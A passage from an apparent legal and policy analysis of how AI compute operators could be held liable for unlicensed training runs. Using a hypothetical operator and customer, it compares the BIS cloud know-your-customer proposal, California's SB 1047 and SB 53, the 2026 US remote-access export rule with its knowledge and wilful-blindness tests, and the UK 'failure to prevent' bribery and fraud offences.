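A company would have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft and any relevant security breaches in the previous four years. Foreign resellers would have similar duties.

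The deadline was 15 days, but the text did not make clear whether they ran from the transaction "occurring" or from the company's having "knowledge" of it, so a company that learned of a run in week ten could not tell which date applied. The meaning of "knowledge" was also unclear. The proposed definition included awareness of a high probability, which the authorities could infer if a company consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its explanation of the penalties that a company would be in violation if it "knows or should know" of the transaction, and "should know" is the language of negligence. Nobody at Harrow had connected the three accounts, so Harrow would probably have been liable under the explanation but might have escaped liability under the definition.

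The size of a reportable model was also undecided. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover any sufficiently large model unless the government set narrow technical limits. The government planned to publish those limits separately and update them as technology changed. The updates would keep the rule current, but operators would have to recheck which customers it covered.

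One of the proposal's worked examples applies to operators that own part of a customer. A US company invests in a foreign developer, partly as credits for its own cloud service, and has reason to believe that the developer will spend them on training a large model. The company must report the deal and cannot treat the credits as merely an investment. Investors are not presumed to know their customers' plans, as they might be under a stricter law. In another example, a lawful and unreportable run becomes reportable when changes during training push the model over the limit, so a check at the start of the contract would not be enough.

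Filing a report did not stop the run. The Secretary could separately order cloud companies to restrict or refuse accounts linked to malicious cyber activity, but the companies would have had at least 180 days to comply, and Pell needed only 100 days for the run. A licensing regime would need a much faster way to order a shutdown.

The penalties were much heavier than California's. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Twice Pell's rent is $576 million, so with a one in ten chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $57.6 million, more than Harrow's $50 million profit. This barely satisfies the deterrence condition, and only if the authority imposes the maximum and treats the whole rental as the transaction. A missed certification is not tied to a particular transaction, so the $250,000 limit would probably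 apply. Wilful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

### Objections from industry and privacy advocates

Companies complained about the cost of the proposed identification rule. The government estimated the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, a range too wide to show whether they were right. The range was wide largely because the estimated number of affected firms ran from 25 to 1,837. The higher figure counted every telecommunications reseller in the country, although most probably sold no cloud services. The government estimated that checking and recording one customer's identity would take 20 minutes on average. Checking a customer with a complicated ownership structure would take far longer, but few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Most of the expense came from covering every foreign customer,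 and a licensing law could avoid it by covering only customers above a threshold.

Others doubted that the checks would work. Some commenters on an earlier draft thought malicious users were savvy enough to evade them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but called the measures deficient and ineffective. This criticism is more convincing for hacking than for training, because a hacker can rent a cheap server under a stolen identity and abandon it within days, while a developer needs tens of thousands of chips for months and has to pay over $100 million.

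A harder problem is that the operator would have to vouch for information it cannot observe directly. Allison and Triolo point out that cloud companies can tell when a customer uses a lot of computing power, but would probably depend on the customer to tell them about its security breaches. Under the proposal, the company would still have to certify that its report was "true, correct, and complete", and would have 15 days to correct any mistake it learned of. Allison and Triolo suggest an international arrangement in which developers report to their own governments and cloud companies only confirm that the developers have done so. This would be similar to checking a licence number, and much less demanding for Harrow than describing Pell's security.

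Some commenters worried that the proposed identification rule would conflict with European and Californian data protection law. The government replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, and it dropped the idea of verifying national identity numbers. The proposal also limited which employees could see the records. According to Allison and Triolo, US allies worried that Washington would receive foreign companies' trade secrets and could order a cloud company to cut those companies off. French experts had already warned President Macron that the plan could reinforce American dominance in AI. US officials could answer that the training reports would at first concern only a handful of foreign companies, and that most of the important developers in allied democracies had already agreed to share such information. This is a fair answer about training reports but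 not about identity checks, which applied to every foreign customer.

Commenters also predicted that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States. The government promised to consider the competitive damage before restricting any accounts. A treaty that bound operators in every major country would leave customers with fewer alternatives.

### What became of the two texts

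In his SB 1047 veto message, Newsom agreed that California needed safety rules but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, an objection that was not specifically about operators. The state tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 2 September, states in its opening summary that the bill requires operators of computing clusters to obtain information about customers. But its list of main provisions includes no such duty, so the sentence may have been left over from an earlier version.

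The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September, does not include the duty. It uses the term "computing cluster" only for a planned public facility. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Harrow would have no duties under it as an operator. Pell would have to publish some information before releasing its model, but a young company with little revenue would be too small for those fines.

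The Commerce Department had been expected to finish its rule by the end of 2024. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order that called for the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order on identifying foreign customers remained in place, but the proposal's formal status in late 2026 is unclear. The rule now in force for operators is a separate one on remote access to advanced chips, issued in November 2026.

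## The US remote-access rule of November 2026: knowledge, red flags and wilful blindness

Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a US licence to rent large numbers of advanced American chips to Chinese companies. Of the rules now in force, this is the closest to the one Harrow would face under an AI licensing regime. The licence covers the chips rather than training, and the need for one depends on who the customer is, not on the size of the model. But the operator's problem is similar, because its liability depends on what it knew about a customer that may have good reason to hide the truth.

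McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the rule targets Chinese companies' ability to rent chips they could not buy, the gap that prompted the first research proposals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but according to BIS (2026) the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. As an "interim final" rule, it binds companies immediately, while the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

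### How an export rule reaches a rented server

BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An export took place when hardware or software left the country, not when a foreign customer logged in. A Malaysian company could therefore buy servers lawfully and rent them to a Chinese firm that could not have bought them itself.

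BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence, under a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, to send chips to a data centre if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a covered customer. It does not classify logging in as an export. A licence can also be needed after the chips are delivered, because the regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if the item does not move. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and later starts renting them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change.

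Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale. This makes it a useful model for AI licensing, since an operator cannot avoid it by buying servers second-hand.

Chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside the rule. The rule requires a licence only for an export, a re-export between foreign countries, or a transfer within one, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia causes none of these. So the rule would not apply to Harrow if its data centre were in the United States. Suppose instead that Harrow's 60,000 H100s are in Malaysia.

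BIS had already begun to write conditions on remote access into its licences. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200. Buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures, including customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. The resulting policy is slightly odd, because a Chinese company may get permission to buy H200s while a Malaysian data centre needs separate permission to rent them to that company.

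### Which chips, which customers and how many

The rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign-made products are normally exempt from US re-export rules if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. Section 744.24 removes that exemption, so Harrow could not avoid the rule by having its H100s built into servers in Taiwan.

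A covered customer is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China (including Hong Kong). A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore covered, but a Singapore company with a small Chinese shareholder is not, unless that shareholder turns out to be its ultimate parent. Yet BIS expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on *any* direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those places, which means looking into many customers that the licence requirement does not cover.

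The threshold for a significant volume of computing power is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. TPP is a measure of chip speed: trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For an H100, at its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, this gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The answer is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the doubled speed cancels out the halved bit length. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity in SB 1047's definition of a cluster.

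At the invented price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent, a large sum for most businesses but well within reach of a mid-sized AI company. Pell's cluster is about 79 times the threshold and each of its three accounts is about 26 times, so dividing the order in three would not have helped Pell. The low threshold makes sense for export control, because BIS wants to stop covered companies from running advanced models as well as training them. It would be too low for a licensing regime aimed at frontier training, because on the estimates used for Pell's run, 760 H100s would need between 12 and 20 years to perform 10^26 operations.

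TPP also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer with 800 chips for a weekend has access to as much TPP as one with 800 chips for a year, although the second can train a far larger model. An AI licence based on total operations would need to account for both the number of chips and the length of the rental. But Harrow can apply a capacity threshold on the day it signs the contract, without estimating how fast the chips will run or waiting for usage to build up.

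Chinese online retailers and social media companies can still rent chips for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS exempts these systems because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. Under this exemption, the operator has to ask what the customer is doing as well as who it is. A company that ranks videos on 5,000 chips could use some of them at night to train a language model. Harrow would have to rely on the customer's word, or on the kind of workload monitoring that Heim and colleagues thought promising but unproven in commercial data centres.

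### Services that were already running

Many data centres had Chinese customers before the rule appeared. Operators already providing significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

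That threat differs from a fine because an operator that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose customers to competitors that can. The lost revenue could far exceed the rent from one Chinese customer. The threat would matter much less to a company that planned to leave the business or had set up a separate firm to buy its next servers.

A licensing regime would need a similar window for training runs already under way when the law took effect. Ninety days would cover nearly all of Pell's run. If existing runs could continue during the window, developers would have a strong reason to start before that date, and operators' records would have to show when each run began.

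The rule is clearer about operators that knowingly take on a covered customer than about those that discover one later. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement depends on knowledge at the time of the transaction. If Harrow learned in week ten that Pell had a Chinese parent, it could argue that the transfer had happened in week one, before it knew about the parent. BIS could reply that every further week of service was a new transfer, or that the change of use was still going on. An AI licensing law could avoid this dispute by requiring operators to stop or report a run within a fixed time of learning that it is unlicensed.

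### What counts as knowledge

The export regulations define knowledge in almost the same words that BIS proposed for cloud companies in 2024. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. The authorities can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. The regulations also list "reason to know" as a variant of the term, which sounds closer to negligence and leaves room for dispute about how careless a firm must be to count as knowing.

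BIS's long-standing know-your-customer guidance says that a company should look for red flags, such as a customer who is reluctant to discuss how it will use a product. If the company finds one, it must make enquiries and then reassess everything it has learned. If the concern remains, it should either drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS and wait. If there are no red flags, the company can normally accept what the customer tells it. Data centres can rely on this much less under section 744.24, since BIS now tells them to investigate ownership routinely.

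The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that would reach the company in the normal course of business, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing a product's destination. Doing so gives no protection and usually counts against the company when BIS sets a penalty. An employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, and a firm with no system for getting warnings to senior staff may be blinding itself too. This covers some of what went wrong at Harrow, where the sales representative received an odd email and had no reason to send it to anyone.

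In May 2025 BIS added red flags for advanced chips. One is a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, when the United States introduced its main controls on them. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it is buying. BIS also recommended checking when a new customer was incorporated and who owned it. In a separate statement, it warned that a licence might be necessary if a supplier or cloud company knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The 2026 rule went further by making the location of the customer's headquarters enough to require a licence, whatever the model was for.

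Some of these red flags are stronger evidence than others. A buyer whose data centre lacks the electricity to run the chips it ordered is probably sending them somewhere else, and a supplier can check the power supply with an engineer and a few documents. But almost no AI start-up has a purchasing record from before October 2022, so Pell and many of Harrow's honest customers would trigger that flag. A red flag is supposed to lead to a question rather than a refusal, but a salesperson with a queue of established customers may refuse without asking.

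A licensing regime could use more precise red flags, such as a blank licence number, separate accounts with the same billing address, or clusters that exchange data constantly although they supposedly belong to different customers. Each points to a particular breach, and Harrow already holds the information it needs to check for them.

In 2004 BIS proposed to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not" in its definition of knowledge, judge awareness by the standard of a reasonable person, and add a safe harbour for companies that took specified steps and resolved every red flag. It never adopted these changes. They would have protected companies that did careful work, but made the standard easier to breach. A law on AI training would have to offer roughly the same bargain to get operators to look hard for unlicensed runs.

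### Where BIS need not prove knowledge

Lawyers often describe US export control as a strict-liability system because the government can impose most civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the law. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). But strict liability makes little difference when the duty itself depends partly on what the exporter knows.

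The November rule contains both kinds of duty. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the shipper files certain reports. A supplier that ships to a Malaysian company without a required licence is in breach even if it honestly believed that it didn't need one. Under section 744.24, by contrast, a data centre's Chinese customers trigger a licence requirement only if the supplier has knowledge of them. Without that knowledge, the supplier does not breach the section by shipping without a licence, so strict liability does not apply.

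The regulations also forbid anyone to sell, use or service an item they know was exported unlawfully, which can apply to a data centre operator that took no part in the export. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation, so prosecutors must prove more than the awareness that satisfies the civil definition of knowledge.

An AI licensing law could follow either pattern. It could require every operator to confirm a licence number before supplying more than a set amount of computing power, as the Malaysian shipment rule requires a licence regardless of what the supplier knows. Or it could forbid operators to host a run that they know to be unlicensed, which is closer to section 744.24. An unconditional duty seems better for checking licences, because Harrow can always look up a number and the authority can easily prove that Harrow did not. For hosting an unlicensed run, it is fairer to punish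 only operators who knew, since a convincing forgery could deceive even a careful operator.

### The Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness

The leading US case on wilful blindness concerned a patent on a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French firm SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's. SEB later accused Pentalpha of inducing other companies to infringe its US patent, which required SEB to prove that Pentalpha knew of the infringement.

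In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough to establish knowledge. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as too weak, because it would cover someone who was merely reckless and had done nothing to avoid the truth. Pentalpha, the defendant, still lost. The Court could see no reason for it to withhold information from its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

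*Global-Tech* was a patent case, but the Supreme Court took its test from criminal law, and lower courts have since used it in criminal trials. The test requires the authority to prove both that the firm believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and that it deliberately avoided learning of it. In a civil export case, BIS would rely on the definition of knowledge in its own regulations, which is easier to satisfy. That definition covers awareness of a high probability, which BIS can prove by showing that the firm either consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

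Suppose Pell's holding company belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen, which makes Pell a covered customer. The result for Harrow then depends on what its staff did.

| What happened at Harrow | Export-control definition | *Global-Tech* test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody asked who owned the holding company, and nobody suspected a Chinese parent | Probably not met, though BIS could argue that Harrow ignored a red flag | Not met, because nobody held the belief |
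| An account manager concluded from Pell's emails that a Chinese group probably owned it, and renewed the contract without asking | Met, through conscious disregard of known facts | Doubtful. The manager held the belief but took no clear step to avoid the truth |
| The head of sales reached the same conclusion and told staff to drop the ownership question from the order form | Met | Met |

The two tests could give different results in the account manager's case. Failing to ask a question is not obviously a "deliberate action", although a prosecutor could argue that skipping a question that appears on every other renewal form is one. Not asking Pell about ownership would be good evidence of avoidance if Harrow's standard procedure was to ask, but much weaker evidence if Harrow had never asked anybody. A legal duty to ask therefore makes blindness less common and wilful blindness easier to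 prove.

In the careless version, BIS could also try to add up what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount, and the bank had not filed the required reports. Pell's use of three accounts closely resembles this, but the bank's tellers could see all the cheques together, whereas nobody at Harrow saw all the warning signs. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining what several innocent employees knew.

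The same comparison works for AI licensing if the hidden fact is a missing licence instead of a Chinese parent. Harrow's position would then be weaker, because anyone who processed the order form could see that the space for a licence number was blank. If the order was also far above the threshold, it is hard to call that employee unaware of a high probability that the licence was missing. By contrast, an alarm from the workload classifier considered earlier, with its one-in-six accuracy, falls well short of showing a high probability, so a law that relied on this definition would need a separate duty to investigate alarms.

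Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch the word to cover it. Lawmakers can avoid this disagreement by defining knowledge themselves, as the export regulations do. A treaty would especially need a definition, because national courts would otherwise define it differently.

### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This stops an operator from staying under the threshold by spreading Chinese customers' computing across several small sites. If Harrow set aside 200 H100s for Chinese customers at each of four sites in different cities, each site would provide about 3.2 million TPP, far below the threshold. If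 the sites were linked, their combined total of about 12.7 million would exceed it.

Cloud companies link their data centres for ordinary reasons, such as copying customers' files between sites to protect them from fires, and may not know whether they have created a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, and identifies the aggregation rule as a main subject for comments to BIS. Separation could make a customer easier to monitor, but an operator could also use it to get round the rule by cutting a few cables between two sites so that each falls just below the limit.

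It is also unclear which customers' use an operator should add together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from Harrow, each would have about 1.6 million TPP, but the total would be 15.8 million. Counting them together would be sensible if they were fronts for one company, but harsh if they were unrelated. For AI licensing, the total should include only computing power used for the same training run. Customers independently training small models should therefore be counted separately, even if the data centre connects their servers.

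The rule is less useful when a customer splits its training among competing operators. The operators' data centres might count as linked if the customer joined them into one system, but Harrow could act on the connection only if it knew about it.

### Disputes over earlier deployments

Operators also disagree with BIS about what the law was before November 2026. Since November 2023 the regulations have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are *for* a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another covered country. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. Some exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied.

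A year later, in guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) answered that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. This created a risk for any data centre that had received chips in the meantime on the assumption that it did not apply, because using chips with knowledge that they had been unlawfully exported could itself be a violation. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* drew attention to data centres in this position. However, BIS said that "bona fide operators" of data centres whose activities otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop their ongoing use of the chips.

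Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* discusses the sentence under the heading "Safe Harbor?", and the doubt is justified because the reassurance depended on an operator's good faith and its compliance in other respects, rather than on a fixed list of steps. An operator relying on it had to hope that BIS would later take the same view of its conduct.

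The November rule reopened the argument. According to Morrison Foerster, it makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave covered companies remote access. That status probably depends largely on how the word "for" is interpreted. If a Malaysian company owned the servers but rented all of them to one Chinese customer under a contract signed in advance, BIS could reasonably argue that the chips had always been for that customer. The operator could cite BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions, which left cloud services outside the regulations.

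If BIS is right, some operators broke the law before section 744.24 existed, and applying for a licence within the 90-day window might expose the violation. Those operators have to weigh the licence against that risk. Governments that introduce AI licensing could face the same problem with training runs that finished before the law was clear. An express amnesty for operators that hand over complete records by a deadline would give them more reason to come forward than a general assurance to bona fide firms.

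### Does the statute reach remote access?

BIS can regulate only what Congress has allowed it to. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. An operator could argue that section 744.24 exceeds that power by treating a service as a transfer, because a customer who rents a server never possesses the chip, and the server stays in the same rack under the same owner.

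BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, and the claim has some merit. Export law has long imposed conditions on how buyers use sensitive goods, and a condition against renting chips to certain companies resembles a condition against using them to design weapons. The argument is most convincing when the supplier knows about the Chinese customer before shipping the chips, because an export then clearly takes place. It is weaker when an operator has owned its chips for two years and then accepts a new customer.

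US courts have not deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since 2024, so a judge would decide the point independently. But the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency rules. The question may not reach a court until BIS penalises an operator that is willing to contest the penalty. Until then, most operators will probably comply because they need BIS's goodwill to obtain more chips.

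The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and which is still before Congress, would settle much of this. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, over the internet or a cloud service, to items covered by the export regulations. BIS would then not need to find a transfer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the bill is also meant to cover some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by renting servers in Virginia.

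In court, operators can argue that the House would have had no reason to vote for this power if BIS already had it. BIS can answer that Congress often clarifies existing powers, and that a bill passed by only one chamber does not change the 2018 Act. The operators' argument seems somewhat stronger, because BIS itself long treated cloud computing as outside its rules, but it applies mainly to services that begin after the chips have arrived.

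BIS would have to write the rules on which checks Harrow must carry out, because the Act itself would not specify them. The Institute for Security and Technology expects those rules to involve more know-your-customer requirements. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, advises companies to prepare for closer checks on foreign users and to document individual transactions.

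The Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back the Senate version, S. 3519. But the Senate does not appear to have passed either version, and the bill would still need the president's signature. The November rule has weakened one reason to pass it quickly by closing much of the gap. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important step". Operators are left with a binding duty that rests on a disputed reading of the 2018 Act. An AI licensing statute could avoid this weakness by regulating the supply of computing power directly.

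## The UK "failure to prevent" offences and the defence of adequate procedures

British law can avoid most arguments about what a company knew by making it liable for failing to prevent a crime. Since July 2011 a company has been guilty of an offence if somebody acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament created similar offences for tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in 2023.

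### How section 7 works

Before 2011, prosecutors could normally convict a company of bribery only if they proved the guilt of someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind". That was much easier with a small firm whose owner signed every contract than with a multinational whose directors might never hear of a payment to an agent abroad.

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it bribes someone, intending to obtain or retain business or a business advantage for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the company, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone else in the company knew about the bribe.

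The burden of proof is split between the prosecution and the company. The Ministry of Justice's *The Bribery Act 2010*, the official guidance of March 2011, explains that prosecutors must prove the bribe beyond reasonable doubt, although they need not have convicted the person who paid it. The company must then prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, so it loses unless the evidence shows that its procedures were more likely adequate than not.

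Under an AI licensing law on this model, a court would ask why Harrow had no procedure for bringing the warning signs to one person. It would not have to decide whether to combine what individual employees knew.

The offence also covers foreign companies that carry on part of their business in the United Kingdom, even if the bribe takes place elsewhere. Under a similar licensing law, a foreign cloud company with a London sales office could be liable for an unlicensed training run on its machines in Malaysia. But the Ministry of Justice does not think that owning a UK subsidiary is enough by itself to bring a foreign parent under the offence, so an operator might try to avoid a similar licensing law by selling through a UK subsidiary.

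A company with no procedures commits no offence under section 7 if nobody bribes anyone, but Egan and Heim's scheme and SB 1047 would penalise operators for skipping checks even if every customer was honest.

The Bribery Act 2010 obliged the government to publish guidance on prevention, which the Ministry of Justice organised around six principles: proportionate procedures, top-level commitment, risk assessment, due diligence, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. The guidance is not a safe harbour, because a company can follow it and still fail to establish the defence. Departing from it does not create a presumption against the company. The law firm Allen & Overy warned in its *Guidance on adequate procedures under the Bribery Act 2010* that the ministry's guidance might have limited influence, because courts regard interpreting statutes as their job and not the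 government's.

### "Adequate" and "reasonable" procedures

The ministry plainly didn't intend "adequate" to mean that procedures must stop every bribe, because it accepts that no procedures can. A strict reader could still take the word that way, which would make the defence useless, since a company needs it only if a bribe has taken place. Parliament chose different words for the later offences, as the table shows.

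| | Bribery | Tax evasion | Fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | July 2011 | September 2017 | September 2025 |
| What the associated person does | Bribes someone to win business for the company | Deliberately helps somebody else to evade tax | Commits fraud to benefit the company, or a client that the associate serves on its behalf |
| Defence | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or it was reasonable to have none | Reasonable procedures, or it was reasonable to have none |
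| Companies covered | All sizes | All sizes | Large organisations only |

The tax defence, as quoted in Comsure's *After 8 years, the UK is prosecuting its first FAILURE TO PREVENT*, covers the procedures it was "reasonable in all the circumstances" to expect. Mondaq's *Failure to prevent fraud reasonable procedures guidance published* describes much the same two-part defence for fraud.

A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 praised it highly and did not want Parliament to rewrite the defence. It recommended that the guidance make clear that "adequate" demands nothing stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances". If courts agree, the two words lead to the same result. But a new law has no reason to leave this in doubt. If Pell had used a stolen licence number that the regulator's own database confirmed, Harrow's checks would have failed, but it would be odd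 to call them unreasonable.

The option of having no procedures fits AI licensing less well. A landlord that supplies only space and electricity might fairly rely on it, but a cloud company could not, because looking up a licence number costs almost nothing compared with the rent on 60,000 chips.

The fraud offence also shows how a size threshold can exclude companies it should cover. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, an organisation is large if it met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Harrow would count as large even with 40 employees, because its chips are worth nearly $1.9 billion at the price implied by Scher and colleagues (about $31,000 per H100), and Pell alone pays it $288 million. But a reseller with 20 employees and few assets could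 sell the same capacity and meet only the turnover condition. A new operator might also fall outside the offence in its first year because it would have no previous financial year to measure. A licensing law would do better to base its threshold on the amount of computing power supplied.

### What happened when companies relied on the defence

Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees, is the main example of a company that took the defence to a jury. Its managing director had agreed to bribe a project manager at a property firm for help winning contracts worth about £6 million. Skansen had paid £10,000 when a new chief executive discovered the arrangement and stopped a further payment of £29,000. The company investigated, dismissed the managing director and reported the bribes to the police, but prosecutors still charged it.

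At the trial in 2018, Skansen argued that a small local business in an open-plan office did not need elaborate controls, and that its staff hardly needed a written policy to know that bribery was wrong. It had general rules on honesty, contracts that prohibited bribery, and a system in which several people approved invoices. The prosecution pointed out that the company had no specific anti-bribery policy, no compliance officer and no training records, and that it had changed nothing when the Bribery Act came into force. The jury convicted Skansen, but by then the company was dormant and had no money, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment.

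Juries do not give reasons, so nobody knows which of these gaps mattered most. A written policy probably would not have stopped a managing director who was willing to pay bribes. But a small reseller of computing power would be unwise to rely on telling a jury that everyone in its office knew customers needed licences. A one-page policy and a saved record of each licence check would cost little and provide much better evidence.

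Other companies have pleaded guilty or settled instead of relying on the defence at trial. Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, pleaded guilty in 2015, and VinciWorks' *New failure to prevent bribery case should be a wake up call* lists it beside Skansen as an earlier conviction. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay the United Kingdom about €991 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges as long as the company meets conditions that a judge has approved. The payment was part of a settlement of about €3.6 billion with British, French and American authorities. The commodity trader Glencore's British subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to several counts of bribery as well as failing to prevent it. Glencore's £276 million penalty was a record, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra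 Electronics* (2026).

None of these cases tested the defence. The law firm CMS (2023) cautions that such agreements have limited value as precedents, but adds that the authorities have sometimes found even sophisticated controls inadequate because of gaps in them.

The most recent agreement gives more detail about those gaps. On 1 May 2026, in *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd*, the judge (Hilliard, 2026) approved terms for a British defence company over one airport project in Oman and two bids in Algeria. Ultra accepted that its procedures had been inadequate, so again nobody argued over whether they were adequate. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes serious bribery and fraud, charged no individuals.

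Ultra had anti-bribery policies, but HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA lessons from the first SFO DPA in five years* explains that the company had no formal process for assessing bribery risk and that its rules on joint ventures were generic. Employees were supposed to complete forms and get authorisation before bidding, but could easily ignore or bypass these requirements. Out-of-date policies also wrongly classed some countries as low risk, so agents in Algeria avoided the more thorough checks. A compute operator could make the same mistake if it assessed customers' risk using last year's chip speeds or an old list of countries.

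Hilliard agreed that Ultra's "some effort" at prevention was a mitigating factor but did not lower its overall culpability. The penalty started from the profit that Ultra had expected, about £5.33 million in Oman and £1.46 million in Algeria. The parties multiplied it by three for high culpability, took off 10% because the counts overlapped, and then took off 45% for self-reporting and co-operation:

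(£5.329 million + £1.461 million) × 3 × 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ £10.08 million

Ultra made no overall profit from the contracts, so it had none to hand over. If a court used the same multiplier for Harrow and also took its $50 million profit, Harrow would lose $200 million before any discount. By Becker's condition, that loss would deter Harrow only if the chance of punishment were above one in four.

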